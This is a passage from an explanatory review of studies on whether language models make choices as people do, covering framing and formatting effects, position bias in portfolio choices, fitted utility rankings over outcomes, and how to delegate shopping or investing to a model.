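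Games can test whether a model uses a human rule of thumb as flexibly as people do. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng and colleagues had six models play rock-paper-scissors. The ideal player is unpredictable, but the last result influenced the next move in 36 of 90 people and 63 of 126 model runs. The models then played two simple programs. The first repeated a winning move and, after a loss, switched to the move that would beat its own last one. People won 2.0 more rounds than this program on average, and the models won 4.5 more. The second repeated a losing move and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People won 6.4 more rounds than this program, but the models won 6.4 fewer. The models had picked up a human habit but lacked people's ability to adjust when it stopped working.

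Imitation could explain that pattern, and Yechiam and Tarabeih show how crude it can be. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B that two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Since 28 is more than 26, this preference is no evidence of which currency people like. The models still became more willing to accept a certain payment when it was in Tenits.

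In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih had the models read a scientific abstract before deciding whether to accept coin-flip bets. They measured loss aversion as how many times more heavily a loss weighs than an equal gain. GPT-4o's figure was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after one that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. A written description of a human bias can therefore be enough to produce it in a model. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. The experiment also doesn't show that descriptions in the training text have the same effect as those in a prompt.

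### Luxury and practical reasons for buying

A model can make the same choices as people in a different way. Sun and colleagues tested for this using a theory of how people choose between a cheap product and a better one. According to the theory, a shopper first puts the purchase into a category, such as a treat or a staple, by comparing the situation with past ones. The category then determines how much attention the shopper pays to quality and to price. In symbols, a product with quality q and price p is worth

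u = αQ × q - αP × p,

where αQ and αP are the weights on quality and price. Suppose a fancy jam is 2 points better than a plain one and costs $3 more. A shopper in an organic farm shop might see jam as a treat and put a weight of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on price. The extra quality is then worth 1.4 and the extra cost 0.9, so they buy the fancy jam. In a convenience store the weights might be the other way round, which makes the extra quality worth 0.6 and the extra cost 2.1, so they buy the plain one.

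Sun and colleagues created five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, and paired neighbouring versions in both orders, which gave 800 choices. Each choice appeared once with no cue, five times with a luxury cue and five times with a practical one. For a chef's knife, one luxury cue was that the shopper had finished a demanding project and felt they had earned a treat, and the matching practical cue was that this was an ordinary purchase. Further trials varied the price or the description of the better product, bringing the total to about 140,000.

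All 12 models, like people, chose the better product more often with luxury cues than with practical ones. On average, they chose it more than twice as often. The cue about earning a treat had the largest effect, and the cue that the shopper would pay with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest.

The models' sensitivity to quality and price mostly did not change as the theory predicts. A luxury cue should make a chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues measured this in the ten models whose logits they had, by checking how the difference between the logits responded to small changes in price and quality. Only 26 percent of model-cue combinations showed both predicted shifts, and 12 percent showed the opposite of both. In the other 62 percent, the two sensitivities rose or fell together.

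If a coin toss had decided whether each sensitivity rose or fell, 25 percent of combinations would have fitted the theory, so 26 percent is little support for it. But the test is strict, because a combination can fail even when the relative weights change as the theory predicts. Suppose a luxury cue lowers the weight on price from 2 to 1 and the weight on quality from 3 to 2. The combination fails because the model became less sensitive to quality, even though the weight on quality rose from 1.5 times the weight on price to twice the weight on price. Some of the 62 percent may therefore fit a looser version of the theory.

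The models did better on the theory's other step, putting the purchase into a category. When the prompt began with eight examples of shopping situations, changing them all from practical to luxury raised the share choosing the better product from 49 to 74 percent, even though the final question had no cue. Cues also had less effect on products that were already clearly practical, such as dish soap, or clearly luxuries.

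Neither greater size nor reasoning reliably reduced these context effects in models, although more computing power might be expected to, since limited attention partly explains the effects in people. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smallest, although the two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reasoned before answering, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen model without reasoning. Switching on reasoning in the four Qwen models never reduced the effect and significantly increased it in two of them. Reasoning produced the predicted weights in all four, but only for a cue that was almost an explicit instruction to think about either enjoyment or practicality.

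Unlike an extra space, these cues carry meaning. A shopper who calls a knife a reward has said something about what they want, and a good assistant should take it into account. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model might respond more strongly because it understands the hint better. We can therefore infer little from their results on size and reasoning about whether more computing power would stop a model from reacting to spacing or labels.

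Sun and colleagues also had no matched human sample, and instead compared the models with a theory and with earlier findings about people. If people answered the same 140,000 questions and their weights also moved unpredictably, the theory would be at fault. Without that comparison, the results are good evidence that these models don't follow one leading account of human choice, and weaker evidence that they don't choose as people do.

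### Could a human-like process sit behind a faulty reading stage?

A model might weigh gains and losses much as people do but work from a distorted version of the prompt. This would break the second step of the argument, because the model could share our limits and also have a fault that we lack. The fault could equally lie in how the model gives its answer, such as a tendency to say "no" or choose the letter B. Huang's moral dilemmas offer some support for this reply, since averaging over option orders and answer words produced judgements that broadly matched the models' ratings.

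To test the idea, researchers could cross frames with formats. Models and people would answer the disease problem, and many less famous problems like it, in both the gain and the loss wording. Each wording would appear in several formats, for example with a doubled space, with numbers instead of letters, and with the options swapped. Let L be the safe option's lead over the gamble in logits. Then

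L = b + F × loss + G × format + I × loss × format,

where "loss" is 1 for the loss wording and 0 for the gain wording, and "format" is 1 for the new format and 0 for the original. F is the framing effect, G is the push that the new format gives to every answer, and I is the amount by which the format changes the framing effect. If a human-like process sits behind a simple reading or answering fault, G can be large but I should be close to zero.

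Researchers should calculate I from logits where they can, because shares of answers can be misleading. In the table, the new format reduces the framing gap from 46 points to 22 in two imaginary models, but for different reasons.

| Format | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording | Gap in shares | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both models | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 2.0 |
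| New, first model | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 2.0 |
| New, second model | 61% | 39% | 22 points | 0.9 |

In the first model, the format shifts every answer toward the safe option without changing the framing effect. In the second, it weakens the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases also changed the framing gap, but the researchers measured the gap in choice shares, so we can't tell whether the paraphrases changed the framing effect or only shifted answers overall.

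Some questions should include a clearly worse option to rule out random answers, as in a comparison between languages. People would also have to answer in every format, or we could not say that a large G or I was unique to models.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used a similar crossed design with different changes to the prompt. It tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the disease problem and on an invented logistics problem with the same structure. Some prompts named the psychology experiment and others presented the task as routine. On the disease problem, the gap in the share of safe choices between the gain and loss versions was 2 percentage points with the routine prompts and 62 points with the prompts that named the experiment. The gap in people is about 50 points. On the invented problem, naming the experiment raised the gap from 2 points to 79.

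This fits poorly with the idea of a human-like process behind a reading fault. People show the framing effect without being told the name of the experiment, whereas this model seemed to show it mainly when told what was being studied. The effect was larger on the invented problem, so the model wasn't just reciting the published percentages, though it may have learned how subjects in framing experiments usually behave. Adding a single sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect on the disease problem, to -32 points.

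But without the label, the model chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings, and an effect on the logits may not show up in choice shares that close to 100 percent. Bose also ran this test on only one model, with one scenario of each kind. Other models, including those Chandramouli and Gernand tested, showed large framing effects in prompts that did not name an experiment.

The reply is useful only if it leads to predictions that could fail. If a defender blames every mismatch on the reading stage, no evidence can count against the claim of a shared mechanism, but then we can't use the claim to predict what a model will do.

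### Is it reasonable for a text predictor to react to formatting?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that we should understand a language model through the problem it was trained to solve, mainly predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13 percent of the time when it was unlikely. In another example, it could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

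To a text predictor, formatting is evidence. Lettered options suggest an exam, and stray spaces might suggest a hasty forum post. These documents tend to continue differently, so a predictor that ignored the format would make worse predictions. If d stands for the kind of document, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | text) = Σ P(answer | text, d) × P(d | text),

with the sum taken over every kind of document. Suppose writers choose the safe option 80 percent of the time in exam papers and 40 percent of the time in forum posts. If tidy formatting makes an exam paper 70 percent likely, the predictor should give the safe option a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68 percent. If stray spaces reduce the chance of an exam paper to 30 percent, the figure falls to 52 percent. The description of the options hasn't changed, and the predictor hasn't made an error. A survey of research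 on models as consumers, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), reports that invariance to irrelevant context is one proposed axiom for a rational agent. But context that is irrelevant to a choice can still be relevant to a prediction.

Research on people offers a close parallel. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions may not be information equivalent, because a listener may be able to infer something relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. For example, speakers tend to mention whatever stands out, so describing beef as "75% lean" may hint that it is leaner than most. This could explain why people rate it more highly than beef described as "25% fat", though the usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasanter associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea, that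 listeners infer extra meaning from a speaker's wording and sensibly use it.

If that is right, some human framing effects don't come from limited attention or computation, and a model could show them without sharing a human limit. Sher and McKenzie's evidence for their account concerns descriptions of a single quality, such as the fat in beef or a research team's success rate. In *Framing Effects*, a later reference entry, they leave open whether the account also covers choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem.

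The parallel fails because a buyer may learn something relevant about the beef from the word "lean," whereas a stray space may be evidence about the document but not about the gamble. By Sher and McKenzie's standard, the two versions of the prompt are therefore information equivalent for someone choosing between the options, although not for someone predicting the next word.

How far this excuses a model's instability therefore depends on what the model is for. A chatbot's developers train it further to help its users, and a user who asks whether to take €10 for an hour's wait wants a decision rather than a prediction of how a web page would continue. McCoy and colleagues left the study of this further training for later work, because the prediction stage is much longer. Their experiments used tasks with right answers and models that are now old, so they make it plausible, but don't show,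 that prediction habits affect choices.

Someone could test the explanation on a model whose training text is public. If stray spaces make the model reject more offers, similar offers in the training text should be rejected more often when the text around them has stray spaces. If that pattern is absent, the model's reaction would be an error even for a text predictor. The explanation also does not easily account for reactions to unusual tokenizations of the same text, which are not a familiar sign of any kind of document.

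This reply may show that some of the instability is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that models are human-like. If models change their answers because they are predicting how a document will continue, they differ from people in exactly the way the original argument requires.

### Could models be boundedly rational in their own way?

Nothing in Herbert Simon's idea requires the limits to be human ones. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build on a definition from AI research called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program that the machine could run would perform better. If P(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, the bounded-optimal program is

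p* = argmax over p in P(M) of E[performance of p],

which means the program in the set with the highest expected performance. Since the set depends on the machine, different machines can have different ideal programs, which make different mistakes. A brain has to economise on time and energy. A language model has a limited amount of computation for each token and sees text only after a tokenizer has split it.

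This removes the second step of the argument, because a chooser with different limits need not be steady where people are. It also gives up the word "human-like". Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that many human biases are useful adaptations to particular situations. They distinguish these from biases found only in models, such as a preference for one of the words "yes" and "no". A model's lean toward "no" could also be an adaptation, perhaps to raters who reward caution, but that environment is very different from the ones in which people learn to decide.

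Lieder and Griffiths warn that researchers often use "bounded rationality" loosely, without saying which limit is at work or how it causes the error. Infinitely many mechanisms fit such a vague claim. To make a testable claim about a model, a researcher would have to name a limit, work out which errors it should cause, and check that those errors shrink when the limit is relaxed. Models trained to reason at length showed much smaller order effects in risky choices, which roughly fits this pattern, but their advice was no less sensitive to framing, which doesn't.

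Reactions to unusual token splits fail the stricter test of bounded optimality. Ghosh and Jyothi reduced them with further training, so the same architecture could have run a better program, provided the extra training made nothing else worse. A defender could count the resources needed for training as another limit, but would then need to show that the improvement didn't justify those resources.

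### Which version of the claim fails?

The table separates three claims. "Same behaviour" means that models change their choices in the same situations as people do, and only in those. "Same mechanism" means that similar limits explain both models' and people's errors. The last column is for the claim that some limit, whether or not people share it, explains the models' errors.

| Evidence | Same behaviour | Same mechanism | Some form of bounded rationality |
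|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effects and other human-like preferences | Supports it for those questions | Weak support, since imitation predicts them too | Weak support |
| Yes-or-no questions turned around, tested on people | Defeats it for the models that lean toward "no" | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
| A doubled space or a typo | Undecided without human data | Suggestive at most | Leaves it open |
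| The same text split into different tokens | People have no equivalent | Shows a different reading stage, not a different way of choosing | Counts against bounded optimality |
| Luxury and practical cues | Supports it for choices | Counts against one theory of the mechanism | Leaves it open |
| Less sensitivity to order in reasoning models | Closer to people on order, but not on risk | Leaves it open | Supports a role for limited computation |

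The claim that models behave the same way as people is the easiest to refute, because one well-tested difference shows that it isn't true in general. The yes-or-no results are one example. Chen and colleagues found another when they gave budgets to GPT-3.5 and to people, though GPT-3.5 is an old model. A model can also lack a bias that people have. On Bose's version of the sunk cost problem, gpt-oss-120B showed essentially no effect under any condition, whereas people's choices typically shift by about 35 percentage points.

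Differences in behaviour can't directly refute a shared mechanism, because a defender can always add that the model misreads the prompt or has a tighter processing limit than people do. Such additions complicate the claim, and imitation and text prediction explain many of the same results without assuming human limits. The best evidence yet for a shared mechanism would be a framing effect that stayed the same size in logits across every format, in both models and people, but it would not be conclusive because a good enough imitator would also show it.

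## Do unstable choices show that a model has no preferences?

A model that doesn't choose as people do might still have preferences. Some results make that hard to believe, such as the moral preferences that flipped when the options were relabeled, or the price of an hour's wait that nearly tripled in Dutch. There are at least three ways to read such results.

Unstable choices have three possible explanations. One is that the model has no preference between the options, and each answer is only a response to that prompt. Another is that it has a stable preference which the presentation distorts. For example, a model biased toward whichever option is listed first would choose that option unless it clearly preferred the second. The third is that the model has no ready-made preference but constructs one when asked, and the method of asking affects the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that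 people often do this, after participants in their research chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

Instability alone doesn't show which of these readings is correct. People reverse 10 to 19 percent of their choices between the same gambles, and few would conclude that they have no preferences. The pattern of the reversals is more informative. If a model has stable but distorted preferences, its choices should reverse only when the options are nearly tied, and averaging over formats should recover the same ordering whichever formats we average. If its preferences are constructed, its answers should be consistent within each format, but the orderings should differ between formats. If it has no preferences, its answers should be inconsistent even within one format.

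### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster looked for such patterns in an economic choice. They gave 12 models pairs of portfolios drawn from 170 combinations of expected return (2 to 18 percent) and standard deviation (10 to 55 percent). They read the logits for the answers A and B in the seven open-weight models, and relied mainly on repeated answers from the five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the models answered immediately.

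They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is worth

V = μ - β(μ² + σ²),

where β measures dislike of risk. Portfolio A's lead over portfolio B is then

uA - uB = α + κ(VA - VB).

Here κ is how strongly the model responds to a difference in value, and α is the advantage of coming first. Since the first portfolio is always labeled A, α combines position bias with label bias.

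Swapping the two portfolios reverses the sign of the value difference but leaves α unchanged. Subtracting the second lead from the first and halving the result therefore removes α:

corrected gap = ½[(uA - uB before the swap) - (uA - uB after the swap)].

For Gemma 2 9B, the estimates are about 0.72 for α, 0.25 for κ and 0.0079 for β. With these estimates, a cautious portfolio with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 is worth 4.0, and a bolder one with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 is worth 7.7. The formula implies that the model picks the cautious portfolio 45 percent of the time when it comes first and 16 percent when it comes second. The corrected gap is -0.92 logits, or a 28 percent chance of picking the cautious portfolio.

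This arithmetic produces a corrected gap for any pair of answers, even from a model with no preferences. Evidence of preferences therefore has to come from whether the gaps across many pairs are consistent with each other, and they mostly are. Every model passed every monotonicity test, giving a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. The models were also mostly transitive. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, at 0.857, although the paper's text gives the lowest as 0.957. Haiku's score is based on 25 answers to each prompt, so some of its apparent cycles may be sampling noise.

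The models did much worse on two tests of invariance. The first, reflexivity, offers the same portfolio as both A and B:

reflexivity = 1 - |P(A) - P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)).

The score is twice the share of answers that went to the less frequent letter, so an even split scores 1 and always giving the same letter scores 0. Haiku's 0.072 means roughly a 96 to 4 split between identical options. With 20 answers per pair, that is far too uneven to be sampling noise.

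The second test adds a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others. This shouldn't affect the odds of choosing A over B, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

independence = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6.

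| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
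| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The last two columns don't reliably show which model is most stable, because they also depend on κ. Llama 3.1 8B has the best scores in both, but it responds weakly to everything, with a κ of 0.04 compared with Gemma 4's 1.48. Llama is less stable than Gemma 4 if we divide the typical change in log odds by κ. By that measure, the irrelevant portfolio shifted Llama's valuation by the equivalent of about 4.2 percentage points of expected return, and Gemma 4's by about 1.8.

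The monotonicity and transitivity results are good evidence against the idea that these models only respond to labels and positions. But the task is easy, since a model can do well by comparing four numbers.

### What position bias costs

When two portfolios are identical, the model ends up with the same one whichever letter it picks, so Buchanan and Foster argue that failing the reflexivity test has no economic consequence. But their formula includes α for every pair, so coming first can also decide between portfolios that differ. For Gemma 2, α divided by κ is 2.9 points of expected return, and the second portfolio has to offer that much more than the first before the model favours it.

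The paper's appendix shows that position does affect such choices. It reports how often the seven open-weight models picked the same place in the list after the two portfolios were swapped. They never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so in 14 percent of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of pairs that the fitted formula valued equally.

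| Model | Advantage of first place, in points of return | Trade-offs decided by position | Equal-value pairs decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 2.2 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | -0.4 | 4% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.6 | 15% | 59% |

Trade-offs are the decisions that an investor would delegate. If the formula holds, position can change the choice only when the options differ in value by less than the advantage of being listed first, which limits the loss. For Gemma 2 and a $20,000 investment, the largest loss, by the model's own valuation, is equivalent to about $580 a year in expected return.

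The models favored some portfolios over others that the formula valued equally. After the correction for position, the average gap in these pairs was still 1.8 logits, enough for an 86 to 14 split. The formula must be missing something that the models respond to, so in some of these pairs too, position may have overridden a real preference rather than harmlessly broken a tie.

The bias also varies, although the formula treats it as constant. Qwen 3 14B's reflexivity score implies that one letter led the other by more than 7 logits when the portfolios were identical, compared with an average bias of 1.4 when they differed. Much of its bias therefore seems to be tie-breaking, which partly supports Buchanan and Foster's view. Gemma 2's bias doesn't increase in this way when the portfolios are identical. For Qwen 3 8B, even the direction depended on the sample: the bias averaged 0.3 in favour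 of the first portfolio in the main set of pairs and 1.0 in favour of the second in randomly drawn pairs. Subtracting a fixed number from every answer won't remove this bias, so each pair has to appear in both orders.

### The same portfolios in different words

Swapping the order can't correct for the effects of wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with a compact version of the prompt and a reworded version. The compact version lists the figures with few other words, and the reworded version replaces "choose" with "select" and "option" with "portfolio". The table shows each model's estimated dislike of risk, β, multiplied by 1,000.

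| Model | Original | Compact | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Gemma 4's attitude to risk hardly changed, which is consistent with a stable preference and a presentation that distorts the model's choices. Llama 3.1 8B went from being one of the most cautious models to choosing almost entirely by average return. Suppose it compares a portfolio with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 with one that has a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 40. Under the original wording, the formula gives the first a value of 3.9 and the second a value of -3.9. Under the compact wording, the values are 5.0 and 11.7.

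Within each wording, this model's choices were almost perfectly transitive, with scores from 0.979 to 1.000. Constructed preferences should produce consistent answers within a format and different orderings between formats. However, the model responds so weakly to value that, leaving position bias aside, its chance of picking the bolder portfolio would rise only from about 43 to 53 percent at temperature 1, although its choice would reverse at temperature zero.

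A good fit in one format is therefore weak evidence of a preference that holds in others. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many standard utility functions to models' choices between lotteries. The best function predicted 94 percent of new choices by Llama 3.1 8B, the same model whose attitude to risk depended heavily on wording. For a small reasoning model based on Llama, the best function predicted only 60 percent, when guessing would get about half right. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers should check the fit before they interpret a utility function as the model's attitude to risk. The wording results suggest that researchers should also check the fit across formats.

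### Rankings of 500 outcomes

The best-known case for stable preferences covers far more than portfolios. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and combined the answers. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average m(x) with variance s²(x), so that

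P(x chosen over y) = Φ((m(x) - m(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y))),

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability using the bell curve. Utilities fitted this way predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the rankings stayed similar when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, varied the capitalization, punctuation, spacing and spelling, reworded the question, and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated. These tests covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both now old.

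Utilities measured in two formats can be strongly correlated even if many pairs of outcomes change order. If the utilities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r between the two formats, the share of pairs that change order is arccos(r)/π, which is 10 percent for a correlation of 0.95. A high correlation is also easier to get when the list includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes, because the extreme outcomes will probably keep their places. The checks are good evidence that GPT-4o's broad ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about its choices between similar things.

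Mazeika and colleagues interpret the remaining order effects as a sign of indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A regardless of which option was listed first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which treats always answering A as a tie, also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices.

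But a model with a mild preference for the car and a stronger bias towards A would give the same answers. Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too, because it cancels the bias. The logits could distinguish the two explanations, because if the model is indifferent, the logit gap at $3,000, corrected for the bias, should be close to zero.

### When the model can decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenge the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it ranked lives from some countries above others, but on a five-point scale that included one, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. They conclude that such answers are largely a product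 of how the question is asked.

The neutral answers don't prove that the model is indifferent, since developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

Another reason for caution is that the method used to calculate the exchange rates can exaggerate small preferences. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that N lives from a country have utility a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for two countries, one life from the first is worth exp((b1 - b2)/a) lives from the second, so a difference in b of only 2.3a gives a rate of ten to one. If the model hardly responds to the number of lives, a will be small, and a slight preference for one country will look like an enormous difference in value.

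Other models also avoid choosing when they can. A second paper called *Mind the Gap* (2026), unrelated to the one about spaces before answer letters, let 24 models reply that they had no preference or that the answer depended on the circumstances. When asked directly what they preferred, the models gave one of these replies between 48 and 100 percent of the time. But "it depends" doesn't mean indifference, since a financial adviser might say it until the client explains how much they can afford to lose.

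Khan and colleagues also varied the format of opinion questions for five models, by reversing the scale or asking for a number instead of words. The answers often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the typical difference between countries in human surveys. That is a large shift for a change of format, but the 0.114 figure measures differences between populations, and people's answers can also move when the scale changes.

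### Are reversals confined to near ties?

The portfolio results suggest that position matters most when options are close in value. The same pattern appeared in Huang's moral dilemmas and in people's reversals in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a more demanding test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set might be seven versions of a law protecting free speech, each stronger than the last. A model that prefers the fourth version to some unrelated outcome should also prefer the fifth to that outcome. They compared the versions in 100 such sets with 30 other outcomes per set, presenting each pair of options in both orders, and counted how often the model's preference for the versions never weakened as they became more desirable.

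On average, only 59.5 percent of the comparisons passed. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. A model could therefore correctly pick the fifth version over the fourth and still choose the fifth less often than the fourth against the same alternative.

The test is strict, because one dip in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that about 8 percent of steps went the wrong way. A model can also pass without responding to the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 percent with reasoning, but its average choices barely changed from the worst version to the best.

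Ajayi and colleagues argue that near-indifference doesn't explain the failures, because the models usually chose the same outcome almost every time or almost never. But they set the temperature to zero, so a model could give the same answer every time even if it were nearly indifferent. When a model picks the same outcome in both orders, its preference must outweigh its position bias, but could still be weak. Repeating the test at temperature 1, or reading the logits, would show how many of the reversals came from near-indifference.

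Reasoning helped some models, raising GPT-5.4's score from 41 to 59 percent and that of its smallest version, Nano, from 25 to 58 percent. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, since GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the full model with and without reasoning. Scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom, so the inconsistency isn't just noise spread evenly across topics.

### What an average can recover

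Averaging across formats removes a bias only if the formats bias the choice in different directions. Swapping the order of two options works because any advantage one option gets from its position in the first version goes to the other in the second. The biases in a random mixture of wordings may not cancel.

Averaging across prompt formats can create inconsistency. Suppose a model ranks three products in the order A, B, C in one format, B, C, A in a second, and C, A, B in a third. Each ranking is consistent, but A beats B in two formats, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the majority answers form a cycle. Averaging logits instead could avoid the cycle, but the resulting order would depend on how many prompts of each format the researcher included.

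A better check is to estimate the ranking from half of the formats and use it to predict choices in the other half. If it predicts them as well as the model's consistency within a format allows, the model probably has one underlying preference that the formats distort. If the model ranks options consistently within each format but differently across formats, its preferences look constructed. If its choices don't follow a consistent ranking even within a format, there is little reason to say it has a preference. Huang's averaged answers agreed with the models' separate ratings, which supports a single underlying preference. Llama 3.1 8B's portfolio choices support the view that preferences are constructed.

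Researchers can also build the errors into the estimate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines choices from many economic tests and assumes that a model usually follows the softmax rule but sometimes answers at random. With two options and a lapse rate of e, that means

P(A) = (1 - e) × softmax probability of A + e/2.

Random lapses move every choice probability towards 50 percent. They don't account for a constant bias towards the first option, so an estimate that treats errors as random lapses still needs prompts with the options in both orders.

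A ranking that passes all of these checks may still predict little about what a model does when it isn't choosing between options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of seven models' new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

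The models could do better work, since a plea for effort produced the preferred text 77 percent of the time. So a preference shown in these models' choices did not act as a reward. That would count against their having preferences in the everyday sense of wanting something, but it matters less to someone who only needs the model to choose consistently.

### Delegating spending to a model

A user who lets a model shop or invest on their behalf can make it more reliable without settling whether it has preferences. The simplest precaution is to have the software show the model every pair of options in both orders. If the model's choice changes with the order, the software can treat the options as tied and either ask the user or apply a rule the user has chosen, such as taking the cheaper one. This also makes it harder for sellers to gain sales by controlling the order of a list.

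The user should also state the preferences that matter, because a consistent model may still have the wrong ones. Buchanan and Foster found that, under the original wording, the most risk-averse model was nearly four times as risk-averse as the least risk-averse one. An instruction such as "invest for me" leaves the level of risk up to the model, and perhaps to the wording of the prompt.

Developers can also train a particular attitude to risk into a model. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with a target β of 0.0001 and the other with a target of 0.0045. On new pairs of portfolios, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The training also penalised position bias, and reflexivity rose from 0.84 to 0.99 in both versions. The tests used the same style of prompt as the training, so they don't show whether the new preferences would hold under different wording.

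Asking the model for prices instead of choices doesn't avoid the problem. Some shopping agents ask a language model how much a person would pay for various items, given a description of what the person likes, then derive a utility function from the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this method with six models on flights, apartments and hotels. The inconsistencies were so large and persistent that no single utility function could closely fit the full set of judgments. An agent that relies on a function derived this way could therefore book a flight that contradicts some of the model's judgments about what the traveller wants.
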